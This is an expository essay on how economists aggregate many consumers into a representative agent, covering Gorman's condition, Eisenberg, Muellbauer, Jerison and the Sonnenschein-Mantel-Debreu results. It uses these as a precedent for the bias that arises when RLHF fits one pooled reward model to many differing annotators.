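# Representative-agent aggregation bias in economics as a precedent for pooled value learning

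## What are a representative agent and a pooled reward model?

In economics, a representative agent is an imagined decision-maker who stands in for a whole population. Economists choose its preferences so that its choices equal everyone's choices added together. Macroeconomic models, which describe whole economies, commonly use one. AI developers do something similar when they train a language model on human judgements. They collect comparisons from many people and fit one scoring function, called a pooled reward model, to all of them as if a single person had made every comparison. Economists have spent decades working out when a representative agent is a safe simplification and how it fails when it isn't, and some of that work may apply to pooled reward models.

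### How economists get from purchases to preferences

Economists mostly infer people's preferences from what they buy, rather than asking them. To do this, they use a model of how a buyer chooses. The buyer's income and the going prices determine which combinations of goods she can afford. Her preferences rank those combinations, and a utility function assigns higher numbers to the ones she likes better. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling all of them would represent the same preferences.

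The model then assumes that she buys the affordable combination with the highest utility. Solving that problem for every set of prices and every income gives her demand function, which is the amount of each good she buys as a function of prices and income. For example, a shopper who always spends a quarter of her income on bread could have the utility function $\tfrac14 \ln b + \tfrac34 \ln c$, where $b$ is the number of loaves she buys and $c$ is the number of units of everything else. If her income is $m$ and a loaf costs $p$, she buys $m/(4p)$ loaves, so with an income of 400 and a price of 2 she buys 50.

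Her Engel curve for bread shows how her purchases change with income while prices stay fixed. It is a straight line because each extra unit of income adds an eighth of a loaf, whether she is rich or poor. Real Engel curves often bend. Food, for instance, tends to take a smaller share of the budget as households get richer. Whether many people's demand can be treated as one person's depends heavily on whether their curves are straight and have the same slope.

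Indirect utility is the highest utility she can reach at given prices and income. For the bread buyer it is $\ln m - \tfrac14 \ln p - \tfrac34 \ln q$ plus a constant, where $q$ is the price of everything else. Its ingredients are things economists can observe, and it turns "is she better off after the tax?" into a comparison of two numbers. It also gives the demand function back. If $v$ is indirect utility, her demand for good $i$ is

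$$x_i = -\frac{\partial v/\partial p_i}{\partial v/\partial m},$$

a result economists call Roy's identity. Applied to the bread buyer, it returns $m/4p$.

The last piece is the Slutsky matrix. Suppose the price of bread rises from 2 to 2.50. The shopper now buys 40 loaves, ten fewer than before. Part of that drop comes from bread being dearer relative to other things, and part comes from her being poorer, since her old basket now costs 25 more. Hand her the 25 and she buys 42.5 loaves. So the price change alone accounts for 7.5 of the ten lost loaves. The Slutsky matrix is a table of these compensated responses, for very small price changes, with an entry for every good against every price:

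$$s_{ij} = \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial p_j} + x_j \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial m}.$$

If the buyer is maximising a utility function, the table is symmetric and negative semidefinite. Symmetry means that the compensated effect of the price of tea on purchases of coffee equals the compensated effect of the price of coffee on purchases of tea. Negative semidefiniteness implies, among other things, that a compensated rise in a good's price never leads her to buy more of it.

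The converse also holds. Under some smoothness conditions, any demand function that spends the whole budget and has a symmetric, negative semidefinite Slutsky matrix comes from some utility function, and economists can recover the underlying preferences from the choices. But the procedure does not test whether one person made those choices. Economists can apply it to a country's total purchases, and if the totals meet these conditions, they get back a set of preferences, whether or not anyone in the country holds them.

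### Where the representative agent came from

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, traces the practice of letting one person stand for a class back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth. In 1881, Edgeworth analysed trade between two people and called each of them a "representative particular" with a class of competitors in the background. Modern macroeconomic models commonly have only one representative agent, so they leave out trade between agents.

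Alfred Marshall's version of the representative agent was a firm. He wanted to know the normal cost of producing a given total output in an industry where some businesses are growing and others are decaying, which he compared to a forest of trees of different ages. A struggling newcomer or an exceptionally successful giant would mislead him about that cost, so in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, he looked for a firm with "a fairly long life, and fair success", normal management and normal access to the savings from large-scale production. He called it "in a sense an average firm". This was a more modest idea than the modern representative agent. Marshall expected to find such a firm by surveying the industry and using judgement, and he thought it better to pick more than one.

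Lionel Robbins criticized Marshall's representative firm in a 1928 essay, reprinted as *The Representative Firm* (Robbins, 1997). He called it "a somewhat unsubstantial notion" and an afterthought, since he could not find it in the first edition of Marshall's book. *The Paradoxical Fate of the Representative Firm* (1999) dates its arrival to 1891, a year after that edition. Other critics complained that it could not account for economic growth and ignored important differences between firms. Hartley (1996) argues in *The Origins of the Representative Agent* that these attacks drove the representative agent out of economics and that they also apply to its modern uses. Robbins had also remarked, correctly, that the notion, like a ghost, would probably outlast livelier ones.

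The representative agent came back through macroeconomics. After John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936), macroeconomists fitted regressions to national totals and used them to forecast and to advise governments. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised their use in advising governments, arguing that a regression fitted under one policy describes how people behaved while they expected that policy. The standard illustration is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment is low. If a government tries to lower unemployment by raising inflation, people come to expect the inflation and change their wage demands and prices, and the old relation shifts. As Hoover (2010) summarises the argument in *Microfoundational Programs*, such regressions might mimic the economy well and still fail to isolate anything that stays the same when policy changes, which policy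 analysis requires. Lucas and his followers looked for this stability in individual people's tastes and in technology, and built models that begin with an individual solving an optimisation problem.

That explains why the models include individuals, but not why they include only one. Kirman's explanation is that macroeconomists also wanted their models to have a single, stable equilibrium, because otherwise it makes little sense to compare the economy before and after a policy change. A model with one textbook consumer has such an equilibrium, but a model with many may not. There was no usable theorem for getting from the individuals to the total, so the easiest way forward was to assume that the whole economy behaved like one person.

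The usual story may overstate the role of Lucas's 1976 paper. Hoover searched 97 economics journals and found 506 articles after 1970 that mention the Lucas critique, but few of them also mention "microfoundations", the derivation of macroeconomics from individual choice. Use of that word also began to surge in the early 1970s, before the critique appeared. Word counts are weak evidence about motives, since economists may stop naming an idea once they take it for granted, and Hoover suspects that something like this happened with microfoundations. Still, the critique was probably one pressure among several.

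One can also accept the Lucas critique but reject the representative agent. Skott (2023) does so in *The Lucas Critique and Representative Agents*, calling the critique valid and the mainstream answer to it "an abject failure". Lucas's argument requires models of people whose tastes don't shift with policy. The assumption that one imagined person can replace them is separate and needs its own defence.

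### Predicting a group and judging its welfare

Economists use the representative agent for two purposes, and the first is prediction. A positive representative consumer reproduces a group's total demand at every price and level of total income, without implying anything about anyone's welfare. A finance ministry needs only this kind of model to predict how much less bread the country will buy after a tax on loaves.

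The other job is deciding whether the tax is a good idea. For this, economists need a normative representative consumer, whose preferences they can also treat as a measure of the group's welfare. If that consumer prefers the world without the tax, the group counts as better off without it.

For a single shopper, the distinction between predicting choices and measuring welfare hardly matters, because economists normally use the same utility function for both. But suppose a group's total purchases of every good depend only on prices and total income, so that moving income from a poor household to a rich one leaves the totals unchanged. A positive representative consumer can fit this group perfectly, but its utility stays the same after the transfer even though the poor household is worse off. Whether the group as a whole is worse off depends on how much weight each household should get, which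 data on total purchases cannot determine.

Judging welfare, the normative job, therefore requires more of a representative agent than predicting demand, the positive job. An agent can fail at judging welfare and still predict demand without error. For example, Kirman's starkest objection is that the representative can prefer one situation to another while every person it represents has the opposite preference. But if an agent can't reproduce the group's choices, its preferences are no guide to the group's welfare.

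Some representative agents in the literature also fall short of the positive standard. Kirman describes a standard trick in which the economist constructs a consumer whose best choice at the current equilibrium prices matches the group's total. The construction doesn't guarantee that this consumer will match the group at any other point, including the equilibrium the economy reaches after a change of policy.

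### How a pooled reward model works

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Prediction alone doesn't make it helpful, so developers adjust it afterwards. A central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. Then they collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

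The comparisons come from annotators, people who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. This is much easier than writing an ideal answer or scoring one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such feedback. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

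To turn picks like this one into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that an annotator picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes none of these chances, so comparisons can reveal only differences in score. The size of a difference also matters, unlike with the shopper's utility, where only the order counted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that economists already use this formula as the binary logit model of choice.

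The reward model itself is typically a language model with its last layer removed and a single numerical output put in its place. Developers fit it by choosing the $r$ that makes the recorded picks as probable as possible:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

The index $i$ runs over comparisons, and no index identifies the person who made each one. The reward model is pooled because every annotator's picks go into one sum and one function has to account for all of them. Liu and colleagues write that the formula "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback", meaning that all annotators share the same preference mechanism. They add that in practice annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores.

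Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B, and seven pick A. Perhaps all ten mildly favour A, and each would pick it seven times out of ten. Or perhaps seven firmly prefer A and three just as firmly prefer B. The formula assumes the first case. But from these ten picks alone, it gives the same score gap in both cases, $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85 in A's favour, so it doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's choices.

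The last stage puts the scores to work. Developers train the language model to earn a high expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model they started with. A number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the best policy (the rule by which the model chooses answers) has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Suppose that model was equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and no others. With $\tau = 1$ the trained model gives A 70% of the time, matching the annotators' split. With $\tau = 0.25$ it gives A about 97% of the time. If the three dissenters were firm, their preferred answer has nearly vanished.

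Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons in one step. This method keeps the assumption because it uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, with the scores implicit in the language model's probabilities. Rawat notes that it inherits the same aggregation problem. In Rawat's view, pooling many people's comparisons produces a score that reflects some rule for combining people and never recovers a neutral "human preference". That rule is often close to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins.

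A reward model therefore has both of the representative agent's roles. Developers fit it to predict which answer annotators will pick, which is the positive role, and then train the language model to pursue its scores as a goal, which is much closer to the normative role. This training pipeline builds in the step from prediction to welfare, which in consumer economics needs a separate argument that often fails. The question for both fields is what happens when someone fits one agent to many people who differ and then acts on that agent's preferences.

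## When can many consumers be treated as one?

A representative consumer's demand depends only on prices and income, so one consumer can stand in for a group only if the group's total demand for each good depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is divided. In 1953 Terence Gorman worked out exactly when this condition holds.

Suppose Ann spends 50p of any extra pound on food and Ben spends 10p. The government takes £100 from Ben and gives it to Ann. Ann's spending on food rises by £50 and Ben's falls by £10, so together they spend £40 more on food and £40 less on everything else. Their total income and the prices they face haven't changed, so a representative consumer would buy exactly what it bought before, and the model would underestimate food spending by £40. If Ann and Ben had each spent 30p of an extra pound on food, her £30 increase would have cancelled his £30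 cut.

The marginal propensity to consume a good is the share of an extra pound that a person spends on it. Transfers leave totals unchanged only if everyone has the same marginal propensity to consume each good, and it doesn't change as a person gets richer. If Ann spent 50p of an extra pound on food when poor and 10p when rich, a transfer between two people with Ann's tastes but different incomes would change the total, just as the transfer from Ben did.

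### Gorman's condition

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $x_{ik}(p, y_i)$ be the amount of good $k$ that person $i$ buys at prices $p$ with income $y_i$, and let $Y$ be total income. The group needs a function $X_k$ such that

$$\sum_i x_{ik}(p, y_i) = X_k(p, Y)$$

for every way of dividing $Y$ among its members. Brighi and Forni (1989), in *Aggregation Across Agents in Demand Systems*, differentiate both sides with respect to one person's income:

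$$\frac{\partial x_{ik}}{\partial y_i} = \frac{\partial X_k}{\partial Y}.$$

The right-hand side is the same whichever person we pick, so everyone's Engel curve for good $k$ has the same slope. Now move a pound from person $j$ to person $i$. Total income doesn't change, so the right-hand side doesn't either, and the slope for person $i$ must be the same at the new income as at the old one. It can therefore depend only on prices, and demand has to look like this:

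$$x_{ik} = \alpha_{ik}(p) + \beta_k(p)\, y_i.$$

Conversely, adding up demands of this form gives $\sum_i \alpha_{ik}(p) + \beta_k(p)\,Y$, which depends only on prices and total income. So the condition is both necessary and sufficient. People can still differ in the intercepts $\alpha_{ik}$, so at the same income one may buy more bread and another more tea, but they must all divide an extra pound of income among goods in the same way.

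As LaFrance, Beatty and Pope (2005) recount in *Aggregation Theory for Incomplete Systems*, Gorman followed this result in 1961 with the preferences that generate such demands. Their indirect utility is

$$v_i(p, y_i) = \frac{y_i - a_i(p)}{b(p)},$$

where $a_i$ can differ between people and $b$ can't. Economists call this the Gorman form. Roy's identity turns it back into demand:

$$x_{ik} = \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial p_k} + \frac{1}{b}\frac{\partial b}{\partial p_k}\,(y_i - a_i).$$

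The slope is $\frac{1}{b}\frac{\partial b}{\partial p_k}$, which is the same for every person. In many applications, $a_i(p)$ is the cost of a basket that person $i$ buys before anything else, and $b(p)$ is a price index for what they buy with the remaining money.

For example, suppose Carol always buys 10 loaves of bread first and Dan always buys 30, and each then spends a quarter of the remaining money on more bread and the rest on other goods. A loaf costs £2. Carol has an income of £400, so she has £380 left after her first 10 loaves, spends £95 of it on more bread and buys 57.5 loaves in total. Dan has an income of £200, so he has £140 left after his first 30, spends £35 of it on more bread and buys 47.5 in total. Together they buy 105 loaves. If £100 moves from Carol to Dan, each has £300. Carol then buys 45 loaves and Dan buys 60, which is still 105. One consumer with an income of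 £600 who always buys 40 loaves first, and then spends a quarter of the rest on bread, also buys 105.

That consumer is the group's positive representative consumer, and its indirect utility is $V = (Y - \sum_i a_i)/b$. Brighi and Forni prove that if every person maximises a utility function and total demand depends only on prices and total income, then total demand also satisfies the conditions for coming from a utility function. The common slopes make the group's Slutsky matrix the sum of the individual ones, and a sum of symmetric, negative semidefinite matrices is also symmetric and negative semidefinite.

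The Gorman form also gives some help with welfare. $V$ is the sum of the individual utilities $v_i$, and an extra pound adds the same amount, $1/b$, to the utility of whoever receives it. So if a policy raises $V$, the people who gained could compensate the people who lost and still have something left, though they may not actually do so.

### How demanding the condition is

Straight lines with a common slope can give negative quantities at low incomes. Each person spends exactly their income, so the intercepts, valued at current prices, must add up to zero. If one good has a positive intercept, another must have a negative one. In the example, Dan needs £60 for his 30 loaves, and with less than that the formula has him buying a negative amount of other goods. Gorman dealt with this by applying the result only above a certain income. If it has to hold down to zero income, every intercept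 must be zero and everyone must divide their spending in the same proportions, whatever their income.

According to Jackson and Yariv's *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (2018), essentially two cases satisfy Gorman's condition. In the first, everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that a person whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything. In the second, preferences are quasi-linear, meaning that people may have different tastes but spend every extra pound on the same single good. The second case can be a reasonable approximation for a good like salt, since few people buy more salt after a pay rise, but it isn't a plausible description of a household's whole budget.

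The Gorman form allows food to take a smaller share of the budget as people get richer. Dan spends 47.5% of his income on bread when he has £200 and 40% when he has £300. But the form requires him to spend a quarter of his next pound on bread at either income, and the same goes for a millionaire with the same type of preferences. Brighi and Forni call the condition "extremely restrictive" and say that the evidence widely contradicts it. Economists still use the form a lot. Blackorby, Russell and Boyce (1978), in *Estimation of Demand Systems Generated by the Gorman Polar Form*, point out that many of the demand systems in empirical work belong to this class, and that a system belongs to it if and only if it satisfies the conditions for aggregation.

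### If everyone's share of income stays fixed

Gorman required total demand to be the same for every possible division of income. Economists can require less by considering only cases where each person's share of total income is fixed, so that when the total rises by 10%, so does everyone's income. Total income then determines each person's income, so total demand depends only on prices and total income, whatever shape the Engel curves have.

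That alone doesn't make the group behave like one person. Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, notes that it is easy to construct groups with fixed incomes whose combined choices reveal an intransitive preference, which no utility function can represent. He then proves that the problem disappears if each person's preferences are homothetic. They don't have to be the same preferences. If person $i$ has income share $s_i$ and a utility function $u_i$ that doubles when all quantities double, the group buys what a single consumer with this utility function would buy:

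$$u(x) = \max \Big\{ \prod_i u_i(x_i)^{s_i} \;:\; \sum_i x_i = x \Big\}.$$

The utility of a total basket $x$ is the largest income-weighted product of the members' utilities that any division of the basket among them can achieve. Richer members get more weight because they buy more, which implies no judgement about whose welfare matters.

Suppose Ann always spends half her income on food and Ben always spends a tenth of his. If each has £300, they spend £180 on food, or 30% of their total income, and this share stays at 30% as long as they split income equally. One consumer who always spends 30% on food then represents them perfectly. After the £100 transfer from Ben to Ann, she has £400 and he has £200, and they spend £220 on food, or about 37%. A single consumer can still represent them, but it must have different tastes. Eisenberg's result therefore allows much more variety in people's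 tastes than Gorman's, but its representative consumer represents them only for one division of income, and taxes and benefits usually change that division.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, found a much simpler way to compute this consumer. They use the expenditure function $E(p)$, which is the lowest cost of reaching one unit of utility at prices $p$. With homothetic preferences, indirect utility is $y/E(p)$, and Roy's identity gives demand for good $k$ as $y\,\partial \ln E/\partial p_k$. Adding up everyone's demand gives

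$$\sum_i y_i \frac{\partial \ln E_i}{\partial p_k} = Y \frac{\partial}{\partial p_k} \sum_i s_i \ln E_i .$$

The right-hand side is the demand of one consumer with income $Y$ whose log expenditure function is the income-weighted average of everyone else's:

$$\ln E(p) = \sum_i s_i \ln E_i(p).$$

Let $p$ be the price of food and $q$ the price of everything else. Ann's expenditure function is $p^{0.5}q^{0.5}$ and Ben's is $p^{0.1}q^{0.9}$. If their incomes are equal, averaging the exponents gives $p^{0.3}q^{0.7}$, the expenditure function of a consumer who spends 30% of their income on food.

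Geometrically, the formula treats each homothetic preference as a point in a space of functions, and the group's preference is the average of its members' points, weighted by income. This helps to show when a group has the same type of preference as its members. Ann and Ben both have Cobb-Douglas preferences, meaning that they spend constant shares of their budget on each good, and a group of such people always has Cobb-Douglas preferences too. The same isn't true of people who see two goods as perfect substitutes. Each of them spends everything on whichever good is the better value, but Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that mixtures of such people can produce any homothetic preference over two goods in which a rise in the price of one shifts spending towards the other. Some preferences can't be produced by averaging different ones. For example, if a group treats two goods as perfect substitutes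 at a fixed rate, everyone in it must do so at that rate, assuming that they all have homothetic preferences.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev credit Michael Jerison with the converse of Eisenberg's result, that with fixed incomes homothetic preferences are also necessary for a representative consumer to exist in general. Moore and Chipman (1980), in *Real National Income with Homothetic Preferences and a Fixed Distribution of Income*, show that this consumer can be a poor guide to welfare. The economist Arthur Pigou had conjectured that, if tastes and income shares stay fixed, a rise in a group's real income signals a rise in its welfare. Moore and Chipman prove that, with homothetic preferences, this is true if and only if everyone's preferences are identical. The result holds whether "a rise in welfare" means that everybody gains or only that the gainers could compensate the losers.

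Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give an example in which the representative consumer gets even the direction of the change wrong. A group with a total income of 3 always spends 1 on the first good and 2 on the second. A tariff changes the prices from 1 and 64 to 32 and 32. They measure the effect by the equivalent variation, the change in income at the old prices that would be as good or bad for a person as the new prices. For the representative consumer, the tariff is as bad as losing 1.5, or half its income. But the group might consist of one person with an income of 1 who buys only the first good and another with an income of 2 who buys only the second. The second person can now buy twice as much, which is worth 2 to them. The first can buy only a thirty-second as much and loses 31/32. The sum is a gain of 33/32, or about 1. (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev print 63/32, which doesn't follow from their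 formula, but the sign is the same.)

The error always goes in this direction. A person's proportional gain is $e^{d_i} - 1$, where $d_i$ is the fall in their log expenditure function, and the representative consumer's $d$ is the income-weighted average of the $d_i$. Because the exponential function is convex, the same weighted average of the $e^{d_i}$ is at least as large as $e^{d}$. The representative consumer therefore gives the lowest estimate of the total gain among all homothetic populations that could have produced the same demand. This result applies to the sum of gains in money, which can be positive even when one person is nearly ruined, as in the example.

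### If the representative consumer has a different income

Eisenberg's approach keeps Engel curves straight. Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, let them curve without fixing anyone's share of income. He allowed the representative consumer's income to differ from the group's average, and required this consumer to match the group's budget shares (the fraction of total spending that goes to each good) rather than its quantities.

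Suppose the share of income that each household spends on food is 50% minus one percentage point for every £10 of income. A household with £100 spends 40% of it on food, or £40, and a household with £300 spends 20%, or £60. Together they spend £100 out of £400, which is 25%. A household with the average income of £200 would spend 30%, so using the average income would overstate food spending by a fifth. A household with £250 would spend 25%, so the representative income in this case is £250.

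The same £250 works for every other good, provided that the shares all depend on income in the same way. If household $i$'s budget share for good $k$ is $B_k(p) + C_k(p)\,h(y_i)$, the group's share is

$$B_k(p) + C_k(p)\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\, h(y_i)}{Y}.$$

The last fraction is the same for all goods, so one can find a single income $y^*$ for which $h(y^*)$ equals it. In the food example $h(y) = y$ and the representative income is $\sum_i y_i^2 / Y$. Brighi and Forni rewrite this as the mean income $\bar y$ multiplied by $1 + \sigma^2/\bar y^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of incomes. The more unequal the incomes are, the richer the representative household is compared with the average one. If a transfer gives both households £200, the representative income falls to £200 and the predicted food share rises to 30%, which matches the £120 the two households spend on food. With Gorman's representative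 consumer, the predicted share would not have changed.

If the representative income can't depend on prices, $h$ must be a power of income or its logarithm. With the logarithm, the two households' representative income is about £228. LaFrance and colleagues list the commonly used Almost Ideal Demand System among the models with this logarithmic form. If the representative income must be the mean, Muellbauer's theorem again requires straight Engel curves with a common slope.

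Allowing Engel curves to bend also restricts how people can differ. Gorman's form gives each person their own intercept, but Brighi and Forni, correcting Muellbauer's statement of his theorem, show that nonlinear curves rule out these personal intercepts. Tastes can then differ only through the function of income, which can include a household-specific constant. If spending on each good depends on income, its square and its cube, total demand depends on two separate features of inequality, and no single income can summarise both. Economists who wanted Engel curves more flexible than a single consumer allows generally estimated total demand from several statistics of the income distribution instead.

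Muellbauer's representative consumer is therefore more useful than Gorman's, but it requires more information. Someone predicting demand after a tax reform has to know how the reform changes the income distribution, and the national accounts alone don't contain that.

### A test on Spanish households

Economists usually check Gorman's condition by estimating Engel curves and seeing whether they are straight and parallel. They have to assume a good deal about the shape of the curves and how tastes vary between households, and if the check fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong. Four economists avoided these assumptions by testing the condition directly on the purchases of Spanish households.

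Their method builds on a theorem by Sydney Afriat about a single household observed over several periods. In period $t$ the household faces prices $p_t$ and buys the basket $q_t$. Some well-behaved utility function can explain all its purchases if and only if there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of periods $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (q_s - q_t).$$

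Here $u_t$ is the household's utility in period $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is the utility it would get from an extra pound in that period. Under the inequality, the basket from period $s$ can give more utility than the one from period $t$ by at most $\lambda_t$ times the extra money it would have cost in period $t$. A computer can check whether such numbers exist without anyone choosing a formula for demand.

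In the Gorman form, an extra pound is worth $1/b(p)$ to everyone. The test for a representative consumer therefore checks whether any numbers satisfy every household's inequalities with a single $\lambda_t$ shared by all households in each period. Intuitively, if everyone spends an extra pound on the same mix of goods, a change in prices must affect the value of that pound equally for everyone.

The data came from a quarterly survey of household spending. The economists chose couples in which the husband worked full-time outside agriculture and the wife was not in the labour force, which left 342 households with records for five consecutive quarters. They sorted the purchases into 15 groups of nondurable goods and services, such as food at home, tobacco, petrol and restaurants. Tested individually, 326 of the households (95%) passed Afriat's test. The economists excluded the other 16, since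 a household that doesn't maximise any utility function can't satisfy Gorman's condition. The remaining 326 failed when tested together for that condition.

The economists also tested whether several representative consumers would work where one did not. They split the households into 52 groups by age, schooling, household size and number of children. All 34 groups with more than one household failed, including groups of only two. The economists then ignored these characteristics and used an algorithm to look for the smallest number of groups that would pass. That number was between 90 and 103, which means fewer than four households per group on average. The largest group the algorithm found had 19 members.

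It is striking that even pairs of similar households failed, because five quarters of data per household make the test easy to pass and the sample was more uniform than the Spanish population as a whole. But the test makes no allowance for error. Households misremember what they spent, and a small mistake in the records counts as a violation just as a real difference in tastes does. The economists also assumed that tastes stayed the same for the five quarters. Some of the 90 or more groups may therefore reflect noise. The test applies only to Gorman's kind of aggregation, in which only total income matters, so it doesn't rule out Muellbauer's version. It also doesn't measure how wrong a representative consumer's predictions would be, since a group can fail an exact test and still have a total demand close to one person's.

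## Does a group's demand obey the rules that individual demand obeys?

Suppose Emma and Fred each have £6 to spend on tea and coffee, and they can buy part of a packet. The table shows what each buys at two sets of prices, and the last row shows their average.

| | Tea £1, coffee £2 | Tea £2, coffee £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emma | 0 tea, 3 coffee | 1.9 tea, 2.2 coffee |
| Fred | 2.2 tea, 1.9 coffee | 3 tea, 0 coffee |
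| Average person | 1.1 tea, 2.45 coffee | 2.45 tea, 1.1 coffee |

Economists check choices like these against the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under the axiom, a person who buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B never buys B when she could have afforded A. Emma's choices satisfy the axiom. After the prices swap, her old basket would cost only £3, so she must prefer the new one. She couldn't have bought the new one before, because it would have cost £6.30 at the old prices. Fred's choices satisfy the axiom too. He chose his mixed basket when 3 packets of tea would have cost him only £3, and after the swap he couldn't afford the mixed basket, which would have cost £6.30.

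The average person's choices break the rules that individual demand obeys. Each average basket would have cost £4.65 at the prices where the average person bought the other one. With £6 to spend, this person could afford either basket both times, but first chooses the coffee-heavy one and later the tea-heavy one, buying more than twice as much tea after its price doubles. No utility function that rises when a person has more of both goods can produce these choices.

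Gorman's condition concerns transfers of income between people, but one consumer can't represent Emma and Fred even though their incomes stay fixed at £6 each.

### Where the inconsistency comes from

The cause is that the person who gains most when a good gets cheaper spends the gain on the other good. When the prices swap, Emma's coffee costs £3 instead of £6, so she is £3 better off. She spends all of that £3 on tea, which she hadn't been buying, and moves another 80p from coffee to tea. If the prices swapped back, Fred's 3 packets of tea would cost only £3, and he would spend his whole gain on coffee.

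Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, gives a formula for the effect of this pattern on a group. Suppose person $i$ always receives a share $s_i$ of total income. Let $m_{ij}$ be the extra amount of good $j$ she buys with one more pound, and let $S^i_{jk}$ be the entry in her Slutsky matrix for good $j$ and price $k$. The definition of that matrix gives her ordinary, uncompensated response to a rise in price $k$:

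$$\frac{\partial x_{ij}}{\partial p_k} = S^i_{jk} - m_{ij}\,x_{ik}.$$

Adding this up over everyone gives the response of the total. To get the group's Slutsky entry, we then add the effect of compensating the group, which is its total purchases $X_k$ times its response to an extra pound, $\sum_i s_i m_{ij}$. Collecting terms gives

$$S_{jk} = \sum_i S^i_{jk} - C_{jk}, \qquad C_{jk} = \sum_i s_i\, m_{ij}\left(\frac{x_{ik}}{s_i} - X_k\right).$$

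Jerison calls $x_{ik}/s_i$ the person's adjusted demand. With fixed income shares, it is what she buys, scaled up to the whole group's income. The average of these adjusted demands, weighted by income share, is $X_k$, so $C_{jk}$ is a covariance. It is positive when people who buy an unusually large amount of good $k$ for their income also spend an unusually large part of an extra pound on good $j$. Jerison's general version also covers groups whose income shares change with prices.

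A small example shows what the covariance does. Tea costs £1 a packet. A keen drinker buys 5 packets and would spend 20p of an extra pound on tea. An occasional drinker with the same income buys 1 packet but would spend 80p of an extra pound on it. If the price rises by 1p, the keen drinker's tea costs 5p more and the occasional drinker's costs 1p more. Compensating the pair takes 6p, and since their income shares are equal, each gets 3p. The keen drinker is left 2p short and spends 0.4p less on tea, while the occasional drinker is 2p ahead and spends 1.6p more. Together they buy 1.2p more tea because the compensation shifts purchasing power to the person who spends more of it on tea. Each also buys a little less tea because it is now more expensive relative to other things. If those cuts are worth less than 1.2p in total, the pair's compensated demand for tea rises with its price, which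 can't happen with a rational individual.

The formula also explains both cases in which a representative consumer exists. If everyone spends an extra pound in the same way, as Gorman required, the marginal propensities don't vary and every covariance is zero. If everyone's preferences are homothetic, as in Eisenberg's theorem, a person who buys a lot of tea for her income also spends a lot of any extra pound on it. $C$ is then a variance matrix, which is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so subtracting it can only strengthen the downward slope of the group's demand.

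Jerison proves that a representative consumer exists if $C$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite at all prices and incomes, and that symmetry is necessary. With two goods, symmetry always holds because each person spends exactly their income, so Emma and Fred fail only the slope condition. With three or more goods, a slight change in people's tastes is enough to destroy symmetry, and Jerison concludes that a typical economy has no representative consumer. The theorem covers only exact representation. A group with a slightly asymmetric matrix might still behave much like one person, and the theorem doesn't measure how far its behavior would differ.

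### Which rules survive adding up

Individual demand has to follow four rules. The buyer spends her whole budget (adding up), and doubling all prices and her income doesn't change what she buys (homogeneity). Her Slutsky matrix must also be symmetric and negative semidefinite. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that very little of this carries over to a market.

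Their setting is an exchange economy, in which people start with stocks of goods and trade them. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount she wants minus the amount she already has, so it is negative if she wants to sell. In Debreu's version of the theorem, as Kirman sets it out, total excess demand has three properties if every person has textbook preferences. It is a continuous function of prices, it depends only on relative prices, and its value at those prices, summed over all goods, is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. Debreu proved that these are the only restrictions. For any function with these properties and any minimum price above zero, however small, there is a group of people with textbook preferences whose total excess demand equals the function whenever all prices are above the minimum.

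So a market of perfectly rational people can buy more of a good as its price rises, then less as it rises further, and it can have many equilibria, some of them unstable. Total demand can violate the weak axiom, as it did for Emma and Fred. Critics of the theorem have pointed to the minimum price. Yves Balasko argued that economists know something about how demand behaves as a price approaches zero, and that this greatly narrows the class of possible functions. Kirman doesn't think this affects the main point, and it is hard to see how it would help an economist studying a market at ordinary prices.

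Mantel showed in 1976 that the theorem holds even if everyone has homothetic preferences. This is consistent with Eisenberg's result, which gives a representative consumer when preferences are homothetic and income shares are also fixed. In an exchange economy, income is the value of what a person has to sell, so income shares change with prices. If the price of wheat doubles, a wheat farmer's share of total income goes up.

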